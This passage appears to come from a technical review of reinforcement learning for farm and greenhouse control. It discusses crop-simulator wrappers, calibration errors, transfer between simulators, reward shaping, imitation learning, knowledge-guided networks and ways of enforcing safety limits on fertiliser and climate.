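Agronomists built these models to study crops, and Solow and colleagues note that they were not designed for reinforcement learning. Most run as separate programs. A typical run takes a complete management plan and returns the season's results, but a learning algorithm has to choose an action, observe the result and choose again. Researchers therefore wrote wrappers, software that pauses the model at each decision, passes selected variables to the policy, applies its action and calculates the reward.

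CropGym (2021) did this for nitrogen on winter wheat. Gym-DSSAT, for maize, and CyclesGym followed in 2022. CyclesGym is built on Cycles, a Pennsylvania State University model that simulates soil and crops over many years. WOFOSTGym (2025) wraps WOFOST, the Wageningen model used for the European Union's yield forecasts, and covers 23 annual crops and two perennials. For the perennials, Solow and colleagues also had to change WOFOST so that a plant could go dormant and continue into the next year.

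A wrapper normally leaves the simulator's equations, and any errors in them, unchanged. Suppose a nitrogen dose of N kg per hectare raises yield by 24N − 0.08N² kg per hectare, and a kilogram of nitrogen costs the same as 3.5 kg of grain, the price Gui and colleagues use. The best dose is then 128 kg per hectare. If the simulator overstates the first coefficient by 10%, its best dose is 143 kg, and a better learning algorithm will only find that wrong dose more reliably. The grower loses the equivalent of 18 kg of grain per hectare, which is too little to notice at harvest, but each hectare receives 15 kg of unnecessary nitrogen every year.

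Random errors in the simulator also do harm, because training favours policies whose yields happen to be overestimated. Suppose 100 candidate policies would each yield 8 tonnes per hectare in the field, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes. The best policy in the simulator will appear to yield about 8.75 tonnes but will still yield 8 in the field. Real candidates resemble one another, so their errors are not independent and the overestimate from comparing 100 is smaller, but a training run may compare far more than 100.

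### Fitting the model to a real crop

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observations, usually by minimising the average squared error. *Determining optimum plant density and nitrogen rate using field experiment* calibrated the DSSAT crop model for a wheat variety with data from 2017 to 2019. It fitted the dates of flowering and maturity first, then leaf area, plant weight and yield, searching 10,000 random parameter sets. It then compared the model's output with measurements from 2020 that were not used in the fit, though one season is a small test.

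A model's errors can be much larger on new data than on the data used to fit it. When researchers fitted WOFOST to wheat across Europe, its predicted maturity dates were typically off by about 10 days on the fitted data and 19 days on other data.

Solow and colleagues calibrated WOFOSTGym's model of grapevine timing using 6 to 15 years of records for each variety. They used Bayesian optimisation, the same search method as in the lettuce competition, to tune seven parameters in three rounds, for bud break, bloom and veraison (when the grapes begin to ripen). For the ten varieties they report in detail, the typical errors for the three stages add up to 15.6 days on average, compared with 17.3 days for the better of two older fits.

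Most of that improvement comes from Sauvignon Blanc and Semillon, whose totals fell by about seven days each. The average gain for the other eight varieties was about a quarter of a day, and an older fit was better for Malbec, Pinot Noir and Chardonnay. Solow and colleagues do not mention testing on years left out of the fit. Six years of records provide at most 18 dates for estimating seven parameters, so the errors in a new year could well be larger. The calibration also covers only dates, so it gives no evidence that the simulated vine responds correctly to water or nitrogen, and an irrigation or fertiliser policy depends on that response.

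Xu and He (2025), in *NDRL*, did calibrate for yield. They fitted DSSAT to cotton on one farm in Xinjiang, China, and used the fitted model to train a policy that chooses irrigation and nitrogen. The typical yield error was 5.0% in 2023 and 2.7% in 2024, based on four treatments each season. They judged the model suitable for simulating local conditions, but they don't report which data, if any, they kept out of the fit.

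The treatments also varied far too little in nitrogen. All four received 250 kg per hectare in 2023. In 2024, three received 250 kg and the fourth received 225 kg. The farm's data therefore contain almost no information about how cotton there responds to other doses. For 2024, the trained policy chose 264 kg and a rival algorithm chose 300 kg, both above the range tested.

Xu and He claim that their policy's simulated yield beat the best alternative's by 4.7% in both years. Their table supports this for 2023, but for 2024 it gives 7,913 kg against 7,802 kg, a gain of only 1.4%. Both gains are smaller than the simulator's typical error. This alone does not refute the claim, because an error that raises both simulated yields equally would cancel out of the comparison. But an error in the nitrogen response would not cancel, because the two policies apply different doses.

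A simulator that fits experimental plots well may not fit working farms. *Integrating processed-based models and machine learning for crop yield prediction* (2023) tested a crop model against 303 field-trial records and 77 commercial fields. The model's predictions matched the trials on average but were systematically too low for the commercial fields.

### Different answers from the same data

Modelling groups sometimes hold joint exercises in which everyone receives the same data and predicts the same quantities. *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?* (Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed results for two French wheat varieties and one Australian variety. In the French exercise, 27 groups received weather, soil and sowing details, and the observed dates of two growth stages, for 14 combinations of site and year. They calibrated their models in their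 usual way and predicted the dates for eight new combinations, which shared no site or year with the first 14.

The average error was seven days, ranging from three days for the best group to 13 for the worst. Predicting the average date from the calibration data gave an error of about 11 days, so most groups did better than this simple method, but a few did not. The two stages, the start of stem growth and the emergence of the ear, matter to growers because they are close to the recommended dates for the second and third nitrogen doses. A controller that relied on the worst model could time those doses almost two weeks too early or too late.

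Because some groups had used the same equations, Wallach and colleagues could separate the effect of the equations from that of the parameter values. On average, the choice of parameter values contributed more than twice as much to the variation as the choice of equations. Much of the quality of a policy trained "in DSSAT" therefore depends on the parameter values and the data behind them, which the simulator's name does not specify. *The chaos in calibrating crop models* found that practice varied widely on every calibration decision it catalogued, such as what counts as a good fit and which parameters to adjust.

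Different parameter values can produce the same output, which is called equifinality, so a good fit often can't show which values are right. *Options for calibrating CERES-maize genotype specific parameters under data-scarce environments* describes two calibrations of the model for maize varieties, one using the researchers' own station experiments and the other using plant breeders' trials. The two sets of parameters gave similar predictions, although half of the estimates differed by roughly two standard errors or more.

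Equifinality does little harm to a yield forecast for a crop under ordinary management. It is more dangerous when training a controller, because the controller will try unusual nitrogen rates such as 40 kg, where two parameter sets that give matching predictions at the usual 120 kg may give different ones.

### Moving a policy from one simulator to another

Running a policy in a different simulator can show how much it depends on its original one. In AgriManager, Gui and colleagues gave DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles a common text interface so that the same language model could manage crops in all three. Their benchmark has eight tests in three tiers. The first tier changes only the weather, crops or prices. The second changes the readings, the available actions or the goal, and the third changes the simulator. They kept the 6,278 test entries separate from the training data and trained each policy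 three times from different random seeds.

In one third-tier test, they trained the language model on maize in a single simulator and tested it in all three. The scores below are yields in tonnes per hectare after subtracting the cost of nitrogen and water, averaged over the three training runs.

| Where the policy trained | Score in WOFOST | Score in DSSAT | Score in Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOFOST | 6.41 | 3.91 | 10.11 |
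| DSSAT | 4.60 | 6.97 | 9.87 |
| Cycles | 4.21 | 3.05 | 11.35 |
| Nowhere (the original language model) | 5.03 | 1.07 | 10.71 |
| No policy: no fertiliser or irrigation | 0.12 | 1.07 | 4.27 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. Training always improved the policy in the simulator it was trained in. Four of the six moves to a different simulator left the policy worse than the untrained language model, in all three training runs. For example, training in WOFOST raised the score by 1.38 tonnes in WOFOST but lowered it by 0.60 tonnes in Cycles.

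The two exceptions are both transfers into DSSAT, where the untrained model was a very weak baseline because it never gave an answer in the required format, so the simulator treated every decision as doing nothing. All six transferred policies still did much better than applying no inputs, so what they had learned was of some use elsewhere.

This is a warning about real fields, where the policy has also never trained. All three simulators are serious attempts to describe the same crop, so if the policy had learned mainly facts about maize, its training should have helped in all of them. Some of what it learned evidently suited only one simulator, and its high score there did not reveal the problem.

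The experiment involves no real crop, so it doesn't measure the simulation-to-field gap. Changing the simulator also changed other parts of the setup. The WOFOST scenarios came from thousands of locations and offered four dose levels each for nitrogen and water, while DSSAT used one site and let the policy choose any amount up to a limit. Cycles used a different single site, let the policy control only nitrogen and did not show it the grain yield. Its test scenarios were only 13 weather years repeated ten times. Gui and colleagues say no single factor explains the results.

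The gap on a real farm could be smaller, because a developer can match the simulator's readings, actions and location to that farm in advance. It could also be larger, because the three simulators may share simplifications that don't hold in a real field.

Measuring the gap between simulator and field requires a field trial. Researchers would run both the policy and the grower's own plan on real plots, then simulate both with the same season's weather and compare the results. Suppose the simulator predicts 9.0 tonnes for the policy and 8.5 for the grower's plan, but the field produces 8.0 and 8.1. The gap is 1.0 tonne for the policy but only 0.4 for the grower's plan, so a predicted advantage of half a tonne becomes a small loss. If the simulator had overestimated both by one tonne, it would still have ranked them correctly.

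### Training for a simulator that is wrong

Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training so that the policy can't depend on one version of it. WOFOSTGym offers three forms: small random changes to the model's parameters, training on several crops and soils at once, and weather from many past years. The method assumes that the real field lies somewhere within the range of variation. It also leaves the form of the equations unchanged. For example, the wheat model above applies only the worse of the two shortages, and no random change to its parameters would make it multiply them.

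Developers can also add errors to the readings. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, did this for simulated maize in gym-DSSAT. Temperature errors of ±2 °C cut the economic return of a conventionally trained policy by 11.9%, and rainfall errors of ±10% cut it by 7.1%. Small errors in soil moisture cut it by less than 1%.

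Yang then trained a policy on clean readings and gradually added errors. This policy kept 94.4% of its performance when temperature and rainfall errors occurred together, compared with 80.0% for the conventional policy. This is weak evidence because the test used the same kinds of error as the training and took place only in simulation. The paper also contains inconsistencies, such as describing three failed training runs out of five as a 23% failure rate.

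An ensemble combines several models instead of varying one. In the French wheat exercise, the median of all the groups' predictions was off by about three and a half days. This was nearly as accurate as the best group's predictions, and nobody could have known beforehand which group would be best. Ensembles work when the models' errors partly cancel, but they can't remove an error that all the models share.

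The evidence for controllers is less encouraging. Gui and colleagues trained one policy on tasks from all three simulators and tested it on new combinations of simulator, actions and goal. On a DSSAT profit task, it achieved about 86% of the gain of a policy trained specifically for that task. On the WOFOST and Cycles profit tasks, its average score was below that of the untrained language model, though only slightly in Cycles. The policy had already trained in every simulator it was tested in, so training in two and testing in the third would be closer to putting a controller in a real field.

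In system identification, the opposite approach to randomisation, developers use measurements from the actual farm to estimate the simulator's parameters, then train the policy in the fitted simulator. This assumes that the equations are right and that the measurements are enough to distinguish one set of parameters from another. The cotton farm's data don't meet the second condition for nitrogen because all its plots received nearly the same dose. Applying different doses to randomly chosen strips would supply the missing information. In a greenhouse, developers can determine the heating and ventilation parameters from temperature readings within days, but determining the crop's parameters still takes a season or more.

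*A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Crop Prediction Tasks via Dynamic Parameter Calibration* (2026) goes further by adjusting the parameters as conditions change. It reports much better predictions of winter wheat yield than other approaches, but its wheat data appear to be yields that WOFOST generated from historical weather. If so, the results show that the method can reproduce WOFOST's behaviour, but not how well WOFOST matches a real field.

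### Faults missing from the simulated farm

None of these methods prepares a policy for events that the simulator leaves out. Gui and colleagues list no pests, diseases or equipment faults among the readings for their maize tasks, and they describe no way for an irrigation order to fail. A policy trained this way may respond wrongly to its readings on a real farm.

If some of the drippers in a block of plants are clogged, the controller may order 10 mm of water while some plants receive only 4 mm. The controller still adds the full 10 mm to its record of total irrigation, which was always correct in training. If the soil moisture sensor is near a clogged dripper, the controller will order more water and overwater the plants with working drippers. If the sensor is near a working dripper, the controller will not detect the problem, and the plants with clogged drippers will dry out. A simulator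 with a single soil moisture value for the whole field can't represent either case.

Leaving pests out of a simulator creates a similar confusion. If leaf area falls in the simulator only because of cold or a shortage of water or nutrients, a policy may learn to respond by adding water or fertiliser. When insects have eaten the leaves in a real field, that response wastes the water or fertiliser and adds to leaching.

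When Gui and colleagues withheld four of the 15 readings (soil moisture and the three soil nutrients), the trained language model lost more than 80% of its gain over applying nothing, and its average score fell below that of the untrained model. This gives some idea of what losing sensors would do, but the missing readings in that test were visibly absent. A sensor stuck at a plausible value could do more damage, since nothing would mark the reading as false.

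Developers can add many of these faults in the wrapper without rewriting the crop model. They can freeze a reading for a week, deliver only part of an irrigation order, or hide a sensor halfway through the season. Someone still has to decide how often each fault occurs and how severe it is, and repair records from working farms would be a better basis for those numbers than a developer's guess.

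## How is expert knowledge built into what a controller learns?

A developer who can't get enough trials, real or simulated, can leave the controller less to learn. The developer can write most of the policy by hand and leave only a few numbers to be learned, add terms to the reward, record expert decisions for the controller to copy, or train a prediction model on a crop model's output before it receives any field data. All of these methods reduce the data needed by favouring some answers before training starts, which does harm if those answers are wrong.

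### A policy with thirteen open numbers

The simulated lettuce competition in which Liu and colleagues came second was part of the third *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. Teams sent plant spacing and setpoints for heating, ventilation, lamps and CO2 to a web-based simulator, which returned the greenhouse climate, crop growth and net profit. The simulator had four versions, A to D, each with its own weather, greenhouse and lettuce variety. Teams could run version A 1,000 times a day, but the organisers scored them on version D, which was open for one hour and allowed each team 200 runs.

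The Davis team first considered reinforcement learning, which usually needs far more than 200 seasons of data. To get more from the data, they tried model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns its own copy of the environment and a policy then trains in that copy. One part of their copy predicted the indoor climate from the setpoints, the previous indoor climate and the weather outside. The other predicted the state of the plants from the indoor climate and their previous state. This split already built in human knowledge, since it assumes that setpoints affect lettuce only through the climate.

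In such a copy, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors build up. The team's neural network predicted temperature and lettuce weight less accurately 20 steps ahead than one step ahead, and a whole crop takes about 1,000 steps. If a model overestimated the weight by 0.1% at every step, its prediction would be 2% too high after 20 steps and 161% too high after 960. Real errors partly cancel, but training would still favour actions whose profit the model happened to overestimate.

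The team dropped the learned model, though they note that a more powerful network might have worked if they'd had time to build one. The system in *IGrow* (2021) kept its learned greenhouse simulator, recalibrating it with new planting data during the season and then recalculating the control strategy. Recalibration should limit how far the errors build up, and the system did better than expert growers in a pilot with real tomatoes.

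Without the learned model, the Davis team wrote the policy by hand and left 13 numbers to be tuned. These included the temperatures and lamp hours, three CO2 setpoints, lamp strength and the number of days to harvest. The heating and CO2 setpoints switched between their day and night values at sunrise and sunset. Even with only two candidate values for each number, there would be 8,192 combinations, so 200 runs could test only a small fraction.

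Bayesian optimisation is one way to choose which combinations to run. It starts with a few trials, often random, and fits a simple statistical model to their results. The model estimates the profit of each untried setting and how uncertain that estimate is. The next trial tests a setting that looks either profitable or uncertain enough to be worth checking. Its result updates the model, and the cycle repeats until the runs are used up.

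The team used a variant called the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which compares good trials with poor ones instead of estimating profit directly. Suppose that after 40 trials, a day temperature of 19 to 21 °C appeared in six of the best ten (60%) and six of the other 30 (20%), while 25 to 27 °C appeared in one of the best ten (10%) and nine of the others (30%). The first range is three times as common among the good trials as among the rest, and the second is a third as common, so the next trial will probably use a temperature near 20 °C. The standard version compares each setting separately, which is a weakness in a greenhouse, where the best vent setting depends on the heating.

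These are some of the values the search found for the four simulators:

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating setpoint by day, °C | 26 | 20 | 20 | 19.5 |
| Heating setpoint by night, °C | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| CO2 setpoint by day | 1,200 | 955 | 1,200 | 1,130 |
| Lamp intensity | 0 | 64 | 0 | 3 |
| Days to harvest | 38 | 42 | 40 | 37 |
| Net profit | 4.94 | 4.71 | 7.97 | 8.00 |

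On simulator D, the winners scored 8.68, the Davis team 8.00 and the third-placed team 7.96. The search turned the lamps almost completely off and let the greenhouse cool to 6 °C at night before heating it. The lamps' hours don't matter when they are off, so the search had fewer than 13 useful numbers to find.

All of these profits are simulated, and the team tuned the settings on the same simulator that produced the final score. To do the same with real lettuce, a grower would have to raise a 37-day crop 200 times under the same conditions, which would take one greenhouse about 20 years. The best settings also differ too much between simulators to be general rules for growing lettuce. For example, the best day temperature was 6.5 °C higher on simulator A than on D. The competition is good evidence that a small policy takes little computation to search, but it doesn't show how the chosen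 settings would perform in another season.

A small policy also cannot do anything its designers did not think to include. This one could not heat more in the last week before harvest or change its settings after several cloudy days. The winners' score was 8.5% higher, and Liu and colleagues expect that more frequent decisions would help. But resetting all 13 numbers every week would mean choosing about 70 over the crop, and Bayesian optimisation works best with few numbers. The team also found that the method slowed down noticeably beyond about 200 trials.

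The small size helps with assurance because an experienced grower can read all 13 numbers before planting and object to any that look wrong, such as a night setpoint of 6 °C. Nobody can check the thousands of weights in a neural network this way.

### Rewards for good growing conditions

A policy that makes many separate decisions needs feedback before the harvest. Reward shaping provides it by adding terms based on human knowledge to the reward. Liu and colleagues suggest rewarding a controller for keeping temperature and humidity at their best levels, or for using water and fertiliser efficiently.

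Such a bonus can change what the controller learns to do. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and added a seemingly reasonable bonus, but the cyclist learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. A greenhouse controller can similarly keep collecting a bonus by leaving the heating on.

Suppose a developer pays a bonus for every hour in which the air is in a range that lettuce likes. On a cold night, the value of each heated hour per square metre might be:

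| | Profit only, cents | With hourly bonus, cents |
|---|---|---|
| Extra growth | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Heating cost | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Bonus for good temperature | none | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.2 | +0.1 |

A policy trained on profit would leave the heating off, while one trained with the bonus would switch it on. Over 40 nights with ten cold hours each, the heating would cut an €8 profit per square metre by 80 cents, or a tenth. But the training score would rise by 40 cents, so the developer would see an improvement. Liu and colleagues warn that heating for larger lettuces can cost more than the lettuces are worth.

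Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer first gives every state a score, Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, let Φ be 0.3 cents inside the good temperature range and zero outside it, with γ = 1 for simplicity. The controller earns 0.3 cents when the air enters the range, nothing while it stays there, and loses 0.3 cents when it leaves. The bonuses for the night add up to zero, so ten hours of heating again show a loss of 2 cents.

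The general proof is short. Over a season of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

Σ γᵗFₜ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the season, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on the starting state, which no decision can change, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets out the converse, that a bonus based on changes of state must have this form, apart from a standard rescaling of the reward, if it is to leave the best policy unchanged in every possible environment.

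The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of the season matters on a farm because every crop ends in a harvest. Suppose an extra week of heating adds 20 cents' worth of lettuce and costs 25 cents. If the potential is set to half the crop's sale price and the developer forgets to reset it to zero at harvest, training adds another 10 cents to the reward, and the week seems to earn 30 cents, more than the heating costs. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the potential has to be zero in every final state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) derives the bias that remains when training runs stop after a fixed number of steps.

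For a crop, a natural choice of potential is the estimated value of the plants in the greenhouse. The controller gets credit for growth in the hour it happens, even though the sale is weeks away. At harvest the potential drops to zero, which cancels all the early credit, and the controller is credited with the real sale price instead. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work also allows the potential to change over time. This suits plants whose needs change as they grow.

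The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but training often stops before reaching it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential has the same effect as starting estimates for the value of each action. A potential therefore works like a first guess. If the guess is bad, the learner needs extra trials to correct it, and if the trials run out first, the grower gets a policy that still contains part of the error.

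Even a good potential may not speed up learning much. In tests on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed. However, the results were much less sensitive to the size of the bonus than they were with ordinary shaping. That would be useful in a greenhouse, because nobody knows in advance what value, in cents, to assign to an hour at the right temperature.

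Growers' advice is harder to put in this form when it concerns an action, such as watering in the morning, rather than a state. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that a method for converting arbitrary advice into potentials could still change which policy is best. They proposed keeping the advice as an explicit bonus that shrinks to zero by the end of training, so that it guides only the early trials.

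Potential-based shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If that reward omits nitrate leaching, a potential that favours low leaching may change how the policy learns, but the best policy will cause just as much leaching as before. To change the best policy, a developer has to add a term that isn't potential-based, as van Laatum and colleagues did with their humidity penalty. Before adding a term, the developer has to decide whether it is a hint about how to earn the profit or something the grower wants in its own right. Hints belong in the potential, but a goal such as low leaching has to be enforced through a penalty in the reward or a separate limit.

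### Copying an expert's decisions

Growers can often make a good decision without being able to write down the rule behind it. Imitation learning trains a policy to act like an expert, using a record of what the expert observed and did.

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, adjusts a policy until its actions match the expert's in the recorded situations. This needs no simulator or profit figures, but once the policy is running, its mistakes can lead to conditions that the records don't cover. If it waters slightly too little, the soil becomes drier than it ever was under the expert, and the policy's next decision may be worse because it has no example to follow. If a policy has a 1% chance each week of making a mistake that leads to unfamiliar conditions, 38% of 47-week seasons will include at least one such mistake.

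Adversarial imitation trains the policy in a simulator. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. At every step, the policy receives a higher reward the more likely the discriminator rates its behaviour to be the expert's. Because the simulator also shows the results of the policy's mistakes, the policy can learn to return to conditions the expert would have maintained.

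Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is the basic form of adversarial imitation learning. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) structures the discriminator so that developers can extract a reward function and use it to train new policies when conditions change. With both methods, errors in the simulator carry over into what the controller learns, and training two networks together can be unstable.

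Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded results as well as recorded actions. Suppose a grower opened the vents early on some humid mornings and late on others, and the crops did better after the early openings. Cloning would copy the mixture, whereas an offline method could learn to open the vents early. The danger, as in off-policy evaluation, is that the program may greatly overestimate the value of actions the grower never tried.

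Conservative Q-learning, an example Liu and colleagues mention, lowers the estimates for such actions, so the policy stays closer to what growers have already done. Liu and colleagues recommend offline learning for farms with records of past operation, but the two papers they cite for it come from general machine learning.

Solow and colleagues tested cloning, GAIL and AIRL on simulated barley in WOFOSTGym. The expert was a policy they had trained with PPO to maximise yield under strict limits of 20 kg of fertiliser per hectare and 20 cm of water a season. It supplied 100 seasons of demonstrations. The table shows averages over 15 seasons. A violation is a day on which the policy applied more fertiliser or water after reaching a limit.

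| Policy | Yield, kg/ha | Violations per season | Nitrogen, kg/ha | Water, cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (trained policy) | 4,376 | 0 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4,598 | 0.33 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| GAIL | 2,647 | 0.67 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| AIRL | 2,975 | 4.53 | 28.9 | 1.8 |

Cloning came closest to the expert, which surprised Solow and colleagues. It yielded 222 kg more than the expert, but yields varied by about 800 kg between seasons, so 15 seasons are too few to show that it was better. It also used 29% more water. GAIL and AIRL lost about a third of the yield or more and behaved quite differently from the expert. AIRL's average nitrogen use was 45% above the limit. These two methods have many settings that need tuning, so a single test on one crop is not enough to reject them for farming.

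For safety, the violations matter more than the yields. The expert never broke a limit in the test, but the cloned policy broke one on five days in 15 seasons. A record of an expert stopping just short of 20 kg doesn't show that 20 kg is a limit, and a policy that is slightly wrong about when to stop will sometimes exceed it. The Davis survey recommends demonstrations for safety, but the barley test suggests that good demonstrations are not enough and that the limit has to be applied directly to the doses.

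The test was also easier than learning from a human grower would be. The trained expert based its decisions on the simulator's readings, which the clone could also use. A grower responds to signs that sensors don't record, which a clone can't learn to do, and may decide differently in the same situation next year. Growers' demonstrations are also slow to collect. Barley gives one crop a year, so collecting 100 seasons would take five years on 20 fields, and the growers on those fields would probably not all follow the same policy.

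A trained policy can still be useful as the expert. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, the DSSAT study, used imitation to turn a simulator-trained expert, which can use information no farmer could measure, into a policy that works with the limited observations available on a farm. Solow and colleagues point out that this approach had not been tried in the real world.

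Growers' written rules can also give a controller a starting point for learning. Liu and colleagues describe work by Silva and Gombolay (2019) in which people wrote decision trees for playing games. The trees were used to initialize a neural network, which then improved through reinforcement learning and performed better than it would have without them. The rules for heating, lamps and vents on the March day in the greenhouse could be written as such a tree, though the network would get far less practice in a greenhouse than in a game.

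### Training on a crop model before field data

Knowledge can also go into the model that predicts how crops and soil behave. In knowledge-guided machine learning, a neural network first learns from the output of a crop model and then from a smaller set of real measurements. Developers may also build known causes and effects into the network's structure and penalize predictions that break physical laws.

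In *KGML-ag*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) at the University of Minnesota applied this to nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that soil microbes produce from nitrogen fertiliser. It is a hard test because emissions come in short bursts. The team ran ecosys, a detailed model of crops and soil, for 99 counties in the American Midwest, 18 years and 20 fertiliser rates, which produced about 4.3 million daily records. Their network learned from these records first, a step called pre-training.

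They then fine-tuned the network, adjusting it with real data from six indoor chambers of maize, each with two square metres of soil, over three growing seasons. Because they had so few measurements, they created 1,000 slightly different versions of each day, each by averaging 16 randomly chosen hours out of the 24. They fine-tuned on five chambers and tested on the sixth, repeating this until every chamber had served as the test.

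The network's structure also encoded expert knowledge. One part predicted soil nitrate, ammonium, soil moisture and carbon dioxide emissions, and a second part used those predictions to estimate nitrous oxide. This follows the order of events in the soil and lets a researcher see which intermediate step went wrong.

The gain in accuracy was small. The knowledge-guided network reached an r² of 0.81, where 1 means that predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly, compared with 0.78 for the same type of network without pre-training and 0.80 with pre-training alone. In two chambers, the knowledge-guided network predicted emissions less accurately than the plain one. However, it followed the timing of the bursts better. It also predicted emissions close to zero early in the season, when there were no measurements, while the plain network produced false peaks.

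The test was fairly easy. All six chambers held soil from the same farm and received fertiliser on the same dates, and the network was trained on data from the other five over the same three years. The result shows that the network can predict another chamber, but it is weak evidence that the network would work for another farm or year. The researchers call for tests on independent data.

A follow-up by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge-guided machine learning can improve carbon cycle quantification in agroecosystems*, used much more field data to predict maize and soybean yields and the exchange of carbon between fields and the air. They pre-trained the network on ecosys output, then fine-tuned it with yields from 320 counties and measurements from 11 towers that record carbon dioxide above fields. The network also received satellite estimates of daily photosynthesis.

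On 210 other counties, the network achieved an R² of 0.91 for maize yield and 0.88 for soybean. The figures for ecosys were 0.49 and 0.42, though they came from an earlier study that covered fewer states. The network also did better than a plain network in years with unusually high or low yields.

The benefit was largest when field data were scarce. The researchers repeated the training with data from two to 320 counties and one to seven towers. The plain network performed nearly as well as the knowledge-guided one when it had plenty of data, but did poorly with little, especially on yield. Even before fine-tuning, the pre-trained network beat both ecosys and plain networks trained on small samples, although it still used the satellite data. The smallest sample of two counties still included 21 years of yields from each, more than most farms could supply for a single field.

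This second network also had penalties for breaking mass balance, the rule that carbon can't appear or vanish. A field takes in carbon through photosynthesis and gives it off through the respiration of plants and soil organisms. The difference has to equal the net exchange with the air. In simplified form, training minimises

error against measurements + λ × (plant respiration + soil respiration − photosynthesis − net exchange)²

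where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose photosynthesis takes in 12 grams of carbon per square metre in a day, plants give off 5 and soil organisms 3. The net exchange must then be −4, with the minus sign meaning that the field absorbed carbon. If the network predicts −6, the bracket is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. The calculation uses only the network's own figures, so it works even on days when nobody measured anything.

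A prediction can satisfy this rule and still be wrong. Plant respiration of 6 and soil respiration of 2 would balance as well as 5 and 3, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates of the two remain very uncertain. Penalties of this kind and the network's structure brought the imbalance close to zero but added little to accuracy. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the satellite data and the pre-training, and pre-training mattered more when there were few field measurements.

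The earlier nitrous oxide network had no such penalty, because the nitrogen balance includes losses the researchers could not measure, such as leaching and nitrogen gas. Liu, Xu and colleagues state that its predictions can still violate mass balance. They suggest a looser future rule that would penalise only imbalances above a fixed size.

Fine-tuning can also erase what a network learned in pre-training. The carbon researchers therefore mixed ecosys output with the field data and kept some of the network's responses within 10% of what it had learned before. *Towards Fine-Tuning-Based Site Calibration for Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes the training as five steps, in which the network returns to synthetic data after learning from real yields. Such training helps keep a small, noisy sample from overwriting good knowledge, but it also preserves any errors in the crop model.

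Later work tries to adapt these networks to local conditions. *Spatial Distribution-Shift Aware Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) lets some parameters vary by location, because one set may not suit every region. *Enhanced Agriculture-informed Neural Network by Domain Knowledge* (2026) returns to nitrous oxide. It builds on an earlier network that contained physical structure and had outperformed both purely data-driven models and traditional crop models.

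### Good predictions and good decisions

None of these networks is a controller. A controller must predict how the crop would change under a different action, and a model can predict yields very well without being able to do this.

The carbon network's inputs don't include fertiliser, irrigation or tillage, because the researchers had no such records for individual fields. They assume that the satellite estimates of photosynthesis capture most of the effect of management, which is reasonable for estimating what a field has already produced. But a controller choosing a nitrogen dose in May can't give the network the dose as an input. It also can't supply June's photosynthesis, which will depend partly on that dose.

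The nitrous oxide network takes the fertiliser rate as an input, and its pre-training covered 20 rates from 0 to 336 kg of nitrogen per hectare. But all six real chambers received 224 kg in each of the first two seasons of measurements and 103 kg in the third, so the measurements can't separate the effect of the lower rate from everything else that was different in the third year. For any other rate, the network's predictions come almost entirely from ecosys, and the r² of 0.81 doesn't measure whether they are right.

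The carbon researchers treat control as a later step, writing that reinforcement learning could optimise management if a reliable model of management's effects became available. Their network ran more than a million times faster than ecosys, so a policy could train on far more simulated seasons with such a model. The policy would also learn to exploit the model's errors faster, so researchers would first need to check the model's response to different doses, for instance against yields from randomised strips.

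## How can a controller be kept within safe limits?

The cloned barley policy sometimes exceeded its fertiliser and water limits because it learned only from examples, which don't show where the limits are. A developer can instead write the limits into software that enforces them, whatever the policy has learned. Such software can guarantee that a season's fertiliser orders total no more than 80 kg per hectare, but it can't guarantee an air temperature or the nitrate level in a stream, because the weather and the crop also affect those.

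### From advice to a number

An agronomist might advise that lettuce should not stay damp long enough for mould to take hold. Before a program can act on this advice, someone has to choose a variable to measure, a threshold and a time window. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (Msaad, Harraway and McAllister, 2025) uses a typical limit of this kind, a maximum relative humidity of 80%, checked at every half-hour step of a 40-day crop.

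Each choice leaves out part of the advice. Mould grows on wet leaves, but the sensor measures the air, often at a single point, and a leaf can be colder and wetter than that air. Under the threshold, half an hour at 81% humidity counts as a fault, while three weeks at 79% counts as harmless. With the half-hour window, one damp night of ten hours is counted the same as 20 damp half-hours spread over the crop's growing period, although a long unbroken spell suits mould much better.

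Simulation can't reveal these losses if the crop model leaves out the harm. GreenLight, the tomato greenhouse model used by van Laatum and colleagues (2026), doesn't link disease to yield, so they added climate limits to the control problem. A controller that breaks the humidity limit in simulation therefore incurs only the penalty, and no number of simulated seasons can show whether the limit was set correctly.

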